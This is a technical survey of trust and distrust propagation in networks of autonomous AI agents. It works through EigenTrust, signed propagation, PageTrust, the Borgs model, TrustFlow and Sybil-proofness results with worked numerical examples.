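# Propagating distrust as well as trust in networks of autonomous AI agents

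## How trust and distrust are represented in a network of agents

A reputation system collects, distributes and combines feedback about participants' past behavior, according to a definition by Resnick and colleagues that *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) repeats. One participant can then judge another before dealing with it. eBay built such a system for its buyers and sellers, and researchers designed others for file-sharing networks. AI agents are AI systems that act and deal with others on someone's behalf. They also need to judge other agents before hiring or consulting them. Most of the methods they could borrow pass trust from one participant to the next. But some feedback is negative, and passing distrust along raises difficulties that passing trust does not.

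A firm's purchasing agent, A, needs someone to clean a dataset, and a contractor, D, offers to do it. A has never dealt with D, but it has dealt with two agents that have. B reports five good jobs from D and one bad one. C reports one good job and six bad ones. C may be right, may have misjudged the work, or may be a rival that wants D out of the market. Both reports may also be accurate, if D treats its customers differently. A still has to decide how much to trust D, and in a large marketplace it has to make such decisions constantly. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026), which presents a reputation method for software agents, starts from an agent that must pick a partner out of millions.

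### Links, reports and scores

Researchers represent trust and distrust among agents as a directed signed network. Each agent is a node, and each link runs from the agent that holds an opinion to the agent the opinion is about, with a positive sign for trust and a negative sign for distrust. Direction matters because A may trust B while B distrusts A. Many networks also give each link a number for the strength of the opinion. *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) covers three such networks of people: the product-review site Epinions, the technology blog Slashdot, and Wikipedia's votes on promoting users to administrator. In all three, roughly 80 per cent of the links are positive.

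A's links to B and C rest on direct experience, while what A learns about D is hearsay. Designers of language-model agents differ on how much hearsay agents should use. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents that negotiate repeatedly use none. After each episode, a language model counts the positive and negative things each counterpart did on the public record, and ordinary code turns the two counts into a trust score. Each agent keeps its own ledger. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), agents combine their own evidence with the testimony of others, discounting the testimony so that it can shift a first-hand judgement without overwhelming it.

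An agent that ignores third parties' opinions has very little information about whom to trust in a large network. Victor, De Cock and Cornelis report in *Trust and Recommendations* that the average Epinions user listed about 1.7 trusted people, on a site with more than 700,000 users. Propagation infers how far one agent should trust another from the trust and distrust that third parties express. If A trusts B to degree 0.5 and B trusts D to degree 0.7, multiplying the two values gives A a trust of 0.35 in D. Taking the lower of the two values gives 0.5, and a stricter rule from fuzzy logic gives 0.2. When several chains lead to the same target, a second rule has to combine their results. Two chains lead to D in this example, and their results conflict.

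Propagation also assumes that an agent that does good work can judge the work of others. Victor and colleagues distinguish functional trust, or trust in someone to do a job, from referral trust, or trust in someone to recommend others for it. Only referral trust carries along a chain. B may have translated well for A but be unable to judge whether a dataset is well cleaned.

The resulting trust score can be global, meaning it is the same for every asker, or personalised, meaning it depends on the asker's position in the network. With personalised scores, A and another agent could rightly reach different verdicts on D. In *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics*, Massa and Avesani argued for personalised scores from Epinions data, in which a significant portion of users were trusted by many people and distrusted by many others. No single score can be correct for such a user, and contractor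 D is a small-scale example.

### EigenTrust

The best-known global method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, published in 2003 for file-sharing networks plagued by fake files. Later designs for AI agents still build on it. It begins with subtraction. For each partner j, agent i takes the number of satisfactory dealings and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones:

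s(i, j) = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

Next, the method replaces every negative total with zero and divides what remains by the row's sum, so that each agent hands out shares of trust that add up to one:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0)

This normalisation gives every agent the same total amount of trust to divide, so a dishonest agent can't assign its friends arbitrarily large trust values. The table shows the shares for the purchasing case, with a second contractor, E, added for comparison.

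| Who reports | About whom | Good dealings | Bad dealings | Difference | Share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.80 |
| A | C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | D | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | E | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.75 |
| C | D | 1 | 6 | −5, counted as 0 | 0.00 |
| C | E | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

A now asks its acquaintances and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. D gets 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.20, and E gets 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.80. Kamvar and colleagues justify the weighting by assuming that peers who are honest about the files they provide will probably be honest in their reports too, so they treat referral trust as part of functional trust.

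This first round reaches only the acquaintances of acquaintances. Repeating it brings in their acquaintances, and so on outward. If the network is sufficiently connected, every agent's list of scores converges on the same list whatever its starting point, which is why the result is global. (In linear algebra it is the principal left eigenvector of the matrix of shares, hence the name.) The full method adds a small set of pre-trusted peers, for instance the network's designers, and gives them a fixed portion a of the weight in every round:

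new t(j) = (1 − a) × Σᵢ c(i, j) t(i) + a × p(j)

Here t(j) is the score of agent j, and p(j) is its share of one unit of trust divided equally among the pre-trusted peers, so p(j) is zero for all other agents. The iteration starts from p, and an agent that trusts nobody is treated as placing all its trust in the pre-trusted peers.

The scores can be understood as a random walk. A walker at agent i moves to agent j with probability c(i, j), and j's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run. A clique whose members vouch only for one another would trap the walker and get very high scores if the walker did not also jump back to a pre-trusted peer with probability a at each step. The method therefore depends on keeping the clique's members out of the pre-trusted set, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. When 40 per cent of peers in their simulations formed such a clique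 and served only fake files, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without the method and about 10 per cent with it.

### What the zero hides

C's warning did not change D's score in the calculation above. If C had never met D, C's share for D would also have been zero, and D's score would still have been 0.20. If C had reported five good jobs instead, D's score would have risen to 0.30. A complaint therefore has the same effect as no report. Kamvar and colleagues list this as a drawback of their normalisation, which does not distinguish a peer that agent i has never met from one that has treated it badly. A contractor that has cheated every customer ends up with the same score as one that has just opened.

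Giving newcomers and known cheats the same score also affects how agents choose partners. Newcomers start at zero and would never get work if agents always picked by score, so the simulations in the EigenTrust paper give zero-score peers a fixed 10 per cent chance of selection. Known cheats also score zero, so they share that chance. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that an agent can mix the global scores with its own shares, which steers it away from a partner that has served it badly but does not warn other agents.

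Subtracting bad jobs from good ones loses information even before negative values are set to zero. A contractor with 100 good jobs and 90 bad ones has the same difference, 10, as a contractor with 10 good jobs and no bad ones. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, avoid this by dividing the difference by the total number of points, which puts the first contractor near 0.05 and the second near 1. They then set negative values to zero, as EigenTrust did. Seliuchenko lets flags against an agent reduce its score, but gives them a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for positive links, and doesn't let the score fall below zero.

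The floor is worth keeping because it limits the harm a false complaint can do. Suppose D had in fact done five good jobs for C, and C lied about them. D's score would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The lost 0.10 is the share C would otherwise have passed on, and no lie by C could lower the score further. False complaints have little effect in EigenTrust because all complaints have little effect. Any method that gives C's honest warnings more weight will also give more weight to its dishonest ones, unless it can tell them apart.

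### Why a minus sign is not enough

Leaving the −5 in the table and running the same calculation does not work. Guha, Kumar and colleagues, apparently the first to build distrust into a computational propagation method, explained why in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004). EigenTrust's shares are probabilities, and a walker cannot move from C to D with a negative probability. The eigenvector that supplies the final scores is also no longer guaranteed to contain only real numbers.

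A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean distrust or no opinion. Adding a constant to every score so that the lowest becomes zero doesn't remove the ambiguity. C's totals are −5 for D, 5 for E and 0 for a stranger, F. Adding five to each gives D 0, F 5 and E 10, so F receives half as much trust as E, a contractor that has done five good jobs. The shift is also sensitive to outliers, as Guha and colleagues noted. If C has one partner at −95, the constant becomes 95, and D, F and E score 90, 95 and 100, which hardly separates them. Because every stranger now receives a positive share of C's trust, anyone who can create fake agents can gain trust through them.

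Representing trust and distrust as two numbers preserves distinctions that a single score loses. Victor and colleagues write an opinion as a pair (t, d), with trust and distrust each between 0 and 1. Complete ignorance is (0, 0) and complete distrust is (0, 1), which distinguishes an unknown agent from a distrusted one. The pair also shows when evidence conflicts. An agent with mixed evidence might hold (0.6, 0.4), but subtracting distrust from trust would reduce this to 0.2, the same score as mild trust with no distrust, (0.2, 0). How to pass these pairs along a chain of agents is a separate question, and the hard case is when A distrusts B and B distrusts C. If distrust is treated as negative, multiplying the two values gives a positive result, so A trusts C. Balance theory predicts roughly this of people, but A could just as sensibly ignore B's opinion.

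### Ways to abuse the reports

A false accusation is a negative report about an agent that did not misbehave. It may be an honest mistake, and the agent that receives the report usually cannot tell whether it is. When several participants coordinate false accusations against one target, the attack is called slandering collusion. Waiting for a second opinion does not protect against this attack, because that opinion can come from another colluder.

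Sybil identities are many identities run by one party to multiply its influence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, call them a basic threat to open networks and add that they help a participant evade punishment. They let a single accuser appear to be many. They also harm EigenTrust even when they accuse no one. An attacker that fills the zero-score pool with thousands of fresh identities captures most of the 10 per cent of traffic reserved for newcomers, so honest newcomers are rarely chosen. Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring some effort for each identity, such as solving a puzzle that computers of the time could not solve.

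Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, notes that other researchers call it the change of identities problem. Cheats have little reason to whitewash under EigenTrust, because their scores cannot fall below a newcomer's. They have more reason to do so under a method that ranks known cheats below newcomers. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that cooperation can survive when identities are easy to replace if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, but that this involves an inherent social loss.

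An exclusion cascade is a chain in which removing or distrusting one agent causes others to lose their standing without any new evidence against them. One could start in RepuLink, Wu and Konstantinidis's method, in which agents endorse one another. When an agent collects negative feedback, its endorsers lose reputation, then their endorsers lose a smaller amount, and so on up the chain. The shrinking penalty limits how far the damage spreads, and its purpose is to make endorsers careful. But the penalty depends on the sum of the negative feedback, unweighted by the reputation of whoever gave it, so a false accusation would harm endorsers just as a true one would.

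### The two errors

Any method for acting on reports can leave a bad agent in the network or shut a good one out. Requiring more proof before acting on C's complaint makes the first error more likely, while acting on it immediately makes the second more likely. EigenTrust's 10 per cent allowance is a compromise between these errors. Kamvar and colleagues chose it from experience, to give newcomers a chance without giving malicious peers too many chances.

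Few papers measure both missed attackers and wrongly flagged honest agents in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues measured both in a simulation of 100 agents working on five kinds of task. Some agents built a good reputation in code generation and then cheated in code review. An extension of EigenTrust that confiscates an agent's deposit after verified proof of fraud cut the attackers' success rate to 2.9 per cent, from 21.8 per cent when agents chose partners at random. It missed 4.9 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged 54.9 per cent of honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say the threshold needs tuning and that real use would require appeals and human or institutional oversight for serious penalties.

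## Mathematical models for spreading distrust

EigenTrust discards complaints before propagating trust. Other models keep them but differ in how they treat agents further along the chain. A network of five agents shows most of the differences. The source, s, is looking for an agent to work with. It trusts a with weight 0.6 and b with weight 0.4. Agent a trusts x with weight 0.5, b distrusts x with weight −1, and x trusts y with weight 1. So s receives conflicting opinions of x, and only x can tell it about y.

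### Trust and distrust as matrices

Guha and colleagues put the opinions into two matrices. T(i, j) is agent i's trust in j, and D(i, j) is its distrust of j, each between 0 and 1. Keeping them separate lets an agent both trust and distrust the same partner. In the example, T(a, x) = 0.5 and D(b, x) = 1. A third matrix, B, holds the beliefs that the method spreads, and is either T alone or T − D, depending on the version.

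An atomic propagation is a single inference from existing beliefs to a new one. Guha and colleagues use four, each with its own matrix. Multiplying B by one of these matrices carries out that inference for all agents at once. Bᵀ is B with every link reversed.

| Atomic propagation | Multiply B by | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | B | i trusts j, and j trusts k, so i trusts k |
| Co-citation | BᵀB | i trusts j, and someone else trusts both j and k, so i trusts k |
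| Transpose trust | Bᵀ | i trusts j, and k also trusts j, so i trusts k |
| Trust coupling | BBᵀ | i trusts j, and j and k trust the same third agent, so i trusts k |

A weighted sum combines the four into one matrix:

C = α₁B + α₂BᵀB + α₃Bᵀ + α₄BBᵀ

Guha and colleagues got their best results with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. For AI agents the last two inferences look risky, because k can gain trust through links that it creates. A stranger could gain some of s's trust just by declaring that it trusts a. The calculations below use only direct propagation, so C = B.

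Applying C repeatedly carries beliefs further through the network. Guha and colleagues considered three ways to treat distrust during this process. The table shows the result after k steps and the scores s ends up with for x and y.

| Treatment | B | After k steps | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust ignored | T | Cᵏ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One-step distrust | T | Cᵏ(T − D) | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Propagated distrust | T − D | Cᵏ | −0.1 | −0.1 |

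If s ignores distrust, x gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through a and passes all of it to y. One-step distrust spreads trust first and subtracts distrust only at the last link, so x gets 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, while y still gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. Propagated distrust, also called full signed propagation, puts trust and distrust on one scale and multiplies them along the whole chain, so y also gets −0.1.

These scores add up contributions from paths of every length without discounting longer ones. Guha and colleagues either used the result after a fixed number of steps or summed the results across steps, discounting longer paths. They also had to convert the scores into judgments of trust or distrust. One of their rules ranks all agents by score and labels the top fraction as trusted, with that fraction set to the share of trust links in the data. If most links are positive, an agent with a slightly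 negative score can still be labeled trusted.

One-step distrust was the most accurate treatment in their tests on Epinions data, but its result here is odd. It stops after one step because people discount the judgements of anyone they distrust. Yet s distrusts x and still gives y a score of 0.3 purely on x's word, because the subtraction comes too late to affect what x passes on.

### Enemies of enemies

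Now suppose x distrusts y with weight −1. Full signed propagation gives y a score of (−0.1) × (−1) = +0.1, so s trusts y only because x accused it. A dishonest agent could exploit this by getting a known bad agent, perhaps a second identity of its own, to denounce it. One-step distrust gives y a score of −0.3, because x still has the 0.3 it received through a.

Guha and colleagues use the term "multiplicative distrust" for the rule that produces the +0.1. The rule makes sense if s distrusts x because their values are opposed, since agents that x distrusts may then be good partners for s. But s may instead think that x has poor judgement, and x may think the same of y. In that case s should distrust y even more than it distrusts x. Their term for this second rule is "additive distrust".

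They suggested producing the additive version by replacing every nonzero weight m with exp(m) and leaving missing links at zero. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so distrust followed by distrust now gives a very low score. Two links of −1 combine to exp(−2) = 0.14, while two links of +1 combine to exp(2) = 7.39.

However, this transformation can raise an agent's score when another agent distrusts it. In the example, x gets exp(0.6 + 0.5) = 3.00 through a and exp(0.4 − 1) = 0.55 through b, so b's distrust raises x's total from 3.00 to 3.55. An agent with no connection to s gets zero, which is lower than any distrusted agent's score. Scores are only comparable between agents with similar numbers of incoming paths. Guha and colleagues did not include this version in the 81 combinations they tested.

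Multiplicative distrust also gives contradictory results in loops. Suppose u trusts v with weight 1 and v distrusts u with weight −1. After one pass around the loop, u's opinion of itself is 1 × (−1) = −1, so u distrusts itself. After one more step, u's opinion of v is −1, the opposite of what u declared. The same happens in any loop whose weights multiply to a negative number, and Guha and colleagues warn that repeated propagation can overwhelm an agent's stated opinion. Such loops would be common in a marketplace, since one forms whenever an agent trusts a partner that distrusts it.

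*Random walk-based ranking in signed social networks*, by Jung, Jin and Kang, keeps the multiplicative idea but tracks positive and negative evidence separately. A walker starts at s with a positive sign and changes sign whenever it crosses a distrust link. A node's score is its positive arrivals minus its negative arrivals. Without restarts, x gets 0.3 positive and 0.4 negative arrivals. The difference is again −0.1, but the two counts show that the evidence conflicts.

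If x distrusts y, the signs swap and y still gains 0.1. The method therefore includes factors that weaken conclusions drawn from an enemy's opinions. *Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (2024) explains that balance theory cannot account for every relationship in real networks, where a friend of a friend can be an enemy. *Look before you leap*, which presents a later method, found that signed walkers often spread wrong scores for this reason. Its walk checks the sign of a link before using it.

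### PageTrust

A random walker can also carry warnings without changing sign. In *The PageTrust algorithm*, de Kerchove and Van Dooren extended PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by how often a random walker visits them. They objected to one-step distrust because it gives highly trusted nodes too much power. They wrote that a single negative link from Yahoo! could send a page to the bottom of the ranking, which might encourage sites to attack their competitors.

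Their walkers follow three rules:

1. A walker moves along trust links, or occasionally jumps elsewhere, as in PageRank.
2. At each node it visits, it adds the nodes that this node distrusts to its own blacklist.
3. If it reaches a node on its blacklist, it leaves the network.

The algorithm keeps a matrix with the share of walkers at each node that distrust each other node, instead of simulating individual walkers. If a share q of the walkers arriving at node i distrust i, the algorithm multiplies i's score by (1 − q)ᶜ and rescales all the scores to add up to one. The exponent c is the walkers' "degree of conviction". At c = 0 the method is ordinary PageRank, and for very large c one distrustful walker is enough to remove all the walkers at the node.

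On a single trip from s in the five-agent example, x and y both get 0.3, the same as they would without b's warning. Walkers that go through a never encounter the warning, and those that go through b pick it up but have no trust link to follow from there. The warning affects the scores only if these walkers return to s with their blacklists and set out again. On the second trip, a share of 0.3 would again reach x, but 40 per cent of those walkers visited b on the first trip and leave, so x and y drop to 0.18.

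De Kerchove and Van Dooren found that scores depend heavily on whether walkers remember their blacklists when they jump. In their five-node example, node 1 distrusts node 4, which supports node 5. Without the distrust link, nodes 1, 4 and 5 all score 0.18. If walkers forget their blacklists, node 4 drops to 0.10 and node 5 to 0.11. If they remember, node 4 drops to 0 and node 5 to 0.01, although no node distrusts node 5. Node 1 also rises to 0.31, so an agent would have a reason to falsely report distrust of a competitor.

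To discourage such attacks, they proposed making every distrust link mutual, so that an agent that accuses another is automatically accused in return. They tried this on a six-node network in which node 1 accuses node 3. At a conviction of 2, node 1's score falls from 0.09 to 0.01 while node 3's stays at 0.18. This deters malicious accusers, but an honest agent that reports a cheat would be penalized in the same way.

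The method also lacks a complete proof of convergence. De Kerchove and Van Dooren showed that the scores settle if the blacklists stay fixed, and that the blacklists settle if the scores stay fixed. But the algorithm updates both together, and they had seen this converge only in experiments.

### Adding first, then removing negative scores

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, in *A novel approach to propagating distrust*, published in 2010, proposed a simpler change to the PageRank equations. Their example is a person who asks friends to recommend a doctor. Friends who have seen the doctor are voters, with a fixed positive or negative opinion, and the others ask their own friends. Each agent u gets a trust score t(u), where w(v, u) is the weight of v's link to u and the source has a score of 1:

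t(u) = max(0, Σᵥ t(v) × w(v, u))

Weights run from −1 to 1, and the absolute values of an agent's outgoing weights sum to at most 1. The recommendation is positive if the positive voters have more trust in total than the negative ones.

EigenTrust also replaces negative values with zero, but it does this to each agent's opinion before adding the opinions up. Borgs and colleagues add the opinions first, so one agent's distrust can cancel another's trust. In the example, x gets max(0, 0.3 − 0.4) = 0, and y gets 0 × 1 = 0. If x distrusts y instead, y still gets 0, because an agent with no trust has no influence.

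The limit on each agent's outgoing weights covers trust and distrust together. Agent b puts all its weight on distrusting x, so it can't support anyone else. It also can't take more than 0.4 from x, because its own score is 0.4. If s trusted a with 0.8 and b with 0.2, x would keep 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. A false accuser can therefore lower its target's score by at most its own score, but the equations don't check whether the accusation is true.

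Each score depends on other scores, so the equations could have several solutions. Suppose agent s trusts agents u and v with weight 0.5 each, and u and v distrust each other with weight −1. Any scores that divide 0.5 between u and v satisfy the equations. If u and v weaken their distrust to −0.9, the only solution gives each a score of about 0.26.

Borgs and colleagues proved that the solution is unique if every agent has a path, through links of either sign, to some agent that leaves part of its budget unspent. They assume that two different solutions exist and shrink the network step by step. They remove agents that score zero in both solutions. They also remove agents with positive scores in both, after replacing the paths through them with direct links. They merge pairs of agents that are both positive in one solution and both zero in the other. Eventually only a case like the feud between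 u and v remains, and the condition excludes it. Even in networks that fail the condition, the voters' scores are unique, so the recommendation is too. A linear program finds it in polynomial time.

**The axioms.** Borgs and colleagues also listed six properties that they wanted a recommendation system to have:

1. Two links from one agent to another merge if they have the same sign, and cancel if they have equal and opposite weights.
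2. Some parts of the network make no difference. These are links into the source, links out of voters, agents that no chain of trust links connects to the source, and agents with no path to a voter.
3. A trust link and a distrust link from different agents can cancel at a shared target. The test is to remove both links, redirect both to a new positive voter, redirect both to a new negative voter, or reverse both signs and redirect them to a new voter. If all these changes lead to the same recommendation, the original network must lead to it too.
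4. Trust passes along a chain. If u trusts v, direct links to v from the agents that trust u can replace u's link, provided that nobody distrusts u.
5. An agent's trust in itself doesn't count, and its other links expand to fill the space.
6. If the source's trust links lead straight to the voters and there are no other links, the weighted majority wins.

The paper's system is the only one that satisfies all six axioms. This result is useful because anyone who wants a different system has to say which axiom to give up. Full signed propagation violates the second axiom, since an agent the source distrusts can still change the outcome.

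Borgs and colleagues accept that a friend's friend is a friend and that a friend's enemy is an enemy. They reject "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", partly because the recommendation from a long chain of distrust links would then depend on whether the number of links was odd or even. They also reject "the friend of my enemy is my enemy". They argue that it would be harsh to mark down a doctor because someone you distrust also likes the doctor.

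Whether these choices suit AI agents depends on why one agent distrusts another. Borgs and colleagues describe three kinds of people one might distrust: self-serving people such as spammers, careless people with loud opinions, and political opposites. Ignoring the first two is sensible, since a spammer could say anything to get the result it wants. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring political opposites wastes information, because an opposite's opinions are informative when reversed. Distrust between agents that trade with one another will probably be more like the first two cases. Borgs and colleagues also left out a rule that counts agents as similar if they trust the same people, because a completely distrusted agent could use it to influence recommendations.

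### Who else pays for a warning

When b's complaint brings x to zero, y drops from 0.3 to 0 even though no one has accused it. This is a small exclusion cascade. If y vouched for another agent, and that agent for another, they would all drop to zero too unless they had support from elsewhere, because trust is multiplied along the chain, however long it is.

This outcome is defensible because the 0.3 depended entirely on x's recommendation, and if x is a cheat, y may be its accomplice. The model also doesn't penalize y for its association with x. If a trusts y with weight 0.2, y gets 0.12 from a under the Borgs model, whatever happens to x. Full signed propagation would subtract x's contribution and leave y with 0.02. But under the Borgs model, an honest newcomer whose only reference comes from x loses all its trust, even if b's complaint is false.

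Wu and Konstantinidis send the penalty in the opposite direction, to the agents that vouched for x. Their penalties follow the series

π = γEh + γ²E²h + γ³E³h + …

where E holds each agent's endorsements, scaled to add up to about 1, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The entry of h for agent j is 1 − exp(−βN), where N is the total negative feedback about j and β sets how sensitive the penalty is. It rises from 0 towards 1 as complaints accumulate.

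Wu and Konstantinidis's rule applies to the example if the trust links are treated as endorsements and b's distrust as negative feedback. Agent a endorses only x, so scaling raises that endorsement to 1. With γ = 0.5 and enough complaints to bring h close to 1, a's penalty is 0.5 and s's is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Agent y gets no penalty because it endorsed nobody. The rule encourages a to check agents before recommending them. The Borgs model doesn't penalize a for recommending x, but it does protect s from x's recommendations.

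### Distrusted or merely unknown

The Borgs model gives x and y the same zero as a stranger. Models with richer opinions can distinguish these cases. *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) represents an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to one. It calculates these from counts of good and bad evidence, and when a report passes through an intermediary, it multiplies both counts by the recipient's belief in that intermediary.

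If s's belief in x is 0.1 and x reports ten good jobs by y, s counts only one of them. It discounts reports of bad jobs in the same way. The less s believes x, the less evidence it has about y, so its opinion of y moves towards uncertainty instead of turning negative or flipping sign. This seems the most reasonable treatment of y so far, although y will still get no work if s hires only agents it knows something good about.

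Hang and colleagues also avoid counting the same report more than once by keeping only the most trusted path to each witness. Otherwise, one witness's complaint that reached s through three intermediaries would count three times. In one of their examples, double counting turns 70 good and 5 bad experiences into 118 and 10. Their method assumes that participants can't deliberately change their behaviour to exploit others. A hotel can't remove its fountain for particular guests, but an AI agent can easily treat one customer well and cheat the next.

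Conflicting evidence is another reason for doubt. *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (Khanjanianpak and Lin, 2026) models how beliefs spread among agents that hold a trust value τ and a distrust value δ for each neighbour. Net trust is τ − δ, and contradiction is τ + δ − 1. A neighbour influences an agent only if net trust is above one threshold and contradiction is below another. Opinions (τ, δ) of (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1) both have net trust of 0.2, but their contradiction values are 0.6 and −0.6, so the thresholds can exclude the first neighbour and admit the second. If the thresholds are strict, too few neighbours have influence for the population to reach consensus, and it stays split into groups with different beliefs.

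A single number can also distinguish distrusted agents from unknown ones if it can be negative. *Exponential Ranking*, by Traag, Nesterov and Van Dooren, defines an agent's reputation, which may be negative, as the weighted sum of the opinions about it. It weights each judge's opinions in proportion to exp(reputation/μ), using the judge's own reputation, where μ sets how much differences in reputation matter. Because exponentials are always positive, a distrusted agent's opinions count for less but are never reversed.

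The method has a unique solution if μ is greater than half the gap between the highest and lowest link weights. With weights from −1 to 1, μ must be above 1 to meet this condition, and distrust then has little effect. Just above the limit in the five-agent network, x gets 0.17 of the total weight. Agent y gets the largest share, 0.22, because x, the least trusted agent in the network, gives y its full weight. Traag and colleagues show that smaller values of μ reduce the weight of distrusted agents much more, but their proof doesn't cover those values. Strangers have a reputation of zero and therefore more weight than known cheats, so cheats have a reason to whitewash, or rejoin under a new identity.

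### TrustFlow

All these models give an agent one general reputation, or one opinion per observer, so they cannot show that an agent is a good translator but a poor judge of data cleaning. Seliuchenko's TrustFlow instead gives each agent a vector of scores. In the simpler version, each entry is the agent's reputation in one domain, such as medicine or law. In the more flexible version, the vector has 384 entries and lies in the space a language model uses to represent the meaning of text. Its direction reflects what the agent is good at, and its length reflects how much trust the agent has accumulated.

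Each interaction also has a vector, e, calculated from its content. When agent i passes reputation to j, a transfer operator passes on only the part of i's reputation, R, that matches e. The projection operator, for example, passes on max(0, R · e) × e. Suppose B has a reputation of 0.8 in translation and 0.1 in data cleaning, and recommends D after a data-cleaning job. Then e is (0, 1), and B passes on at most 0.1, all of it in data cleaning. This limits B's influence to the topic, but it still assumes that an agent that is good at data cleaning can judge others' data cleaning.

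In each round, an agent's new reputation is

R(j) = α Σᵢ w(i, j) f(R(i), e(i, j)) + (1 − α) T(j) + C(j)

where f is the transfer operator and w(i, j) is i's weight on j, with each agent's weights adding up to 1. T(j) is a starting reputation based on j's public content, and C(j) brings in outside signals such as payments. Seliuchenko sets the damping factor α to 0.85. Each round then shrinks any difference between two possible sets of scores to at most 0.85 of its size, so the scores converge on one solution wherever they start.

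This argument requires that f never increase the distance between two reputation vectors. Scalar gating, one of TrustFlow's five basic operators, does not meet this requirement, although Seliuchenko states that all five do. It multiplies the whole vector R by the cosine of its angle with e, so changing R's direction also changes the multiplier. With e = (1, 0), moving R from (0.82, 0.58) to (0.72, 0.61) shifts R by 0.104 but the output by 0.120. Scalar gating can increase a distance by a factor of at most 2/√3, or about 1.155. At α = 0.85, α times this factor is 0.98, so the scores still converge, but the argument no longer guarantees convergence once α reaches about 0.87.

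Distrust enters as moderation flags for spam, harmful output, low quality or malice. For each domain, TrustFlow subtracts β times the reputation that flows along flags from the reputation that flows along positive links:

R = α(M₊ᵀR − βM₋ᵀR) + (1 − α)T + C

M₊ holds the weights of the positive links and M₋ those of the flags. The scores converge if α(1 + β) < 1. With α at 0.85, β must be below about 0.176 to meet this condition, and Seliuchenko's choice of 0.15 gives α(1 + β) = 0.9775. Setting negative scores to zero doesn't prevent convergence, because it can't move two sets of scores further apart.

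The condition explains why flags in TrustFlow are so much weaker than distrust in the Borgs model. Seliuchenko's proof lets each agent's positive links add up to 1 and its flags separately add up to 1, so α and a small β must bring the combined total back under the limit. Borgs and colleagues can give distrust its full weight because praise and complaints count toward the same total. Since TrustFlow keeps the two totals separate, an agent can also flag others without reducing its support for its partners.

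In the five-agent example with one topic, no damping and the original weights, b's flag lowers x's score by 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, leaving x and y with 0.24 each. Agent y keeps most of its score, but a cheating agent would also keep most of its score if b correctly reported it.

Flags can still sharply lower an agent's reputation when their severity and their senders' reputations are high. In a test with 50 agents, flagging two malicious agents at a severity of 0.95 cut their reputations by 60 to 66 per cent and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. A flag backed by a cryptographically signed response counts six times as much as one without, which makes it harder to invent the interaction behind a complaint. The test used only accurate flags, and Seliuchenko lists flag accuracy among the conditions for the method's resistance to attack.

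## What can be proved about false accusations and fake identities

Theorists have tried to prove limits on what a dishonest agent can gain, no matter what it reports or how many identities it uses. Most of the theorems concern positive trust, but several of the arguments also apply to distrust.

### Copying the network

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil identities unless it gives every agent the same score. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged. Such a function depends only on the pattern of links and gives no agent a special role.

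The proof constructs an attack. Suppose agent m wants to rank as high as r, the top-ranked agent. It creates a fake copy of every other agent and reproduces all the links, including those to and from itself. The network now has two identical halves joined at m. Since r and its copy have the same pattern of links, a symmetric function must give them the same score. Because m controls the copy, it now has an identity that ranks as high as r. To carry out the attack, m must know the network's links and be able to create as many identities as there are agents. Negative ratings don't prevent the attack, because m can copy them too.

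The theorem does not apply to personalised scores because the agent asking for advice, s, knows which node it is. An attacker can copy s, but s won't start from the copy. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers also break the symmetry, but an agent can still inflate its score by passing all its trust to a fake identity that passes it straight back. If the walker jumps with probability 0.1 at each step, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the trust remains after each round trip. The agent's score then grows to 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 times what other agents give it.

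Sheldon and Hopcroft closed this loophole in 2007 by counting only whether a walker reaches an agent before its next jump. The walker must reach an agent before it can follow any of that agent's links, so those links cannot raise the agent's own score.

Methods based on maximum flow use the same idea. They treat each trust weight as the capacity of a pipe, and j's score is the most that can flow from s to j. In the five-agent network, x scores 0.5, the capacity of the pipe from a. If x creates ten fake identities, any flow to them must pass through x, so none can score more than 0.5.

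But all ten can score 0.5. If that is enough to get a job, x can get ten jobs from one recommendation, or a thousand with more fakes. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore add up the scores of all the attacker's identities and divide the total by the score that the attacker earned by honest work. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds fakes, as it can under maximum flow.

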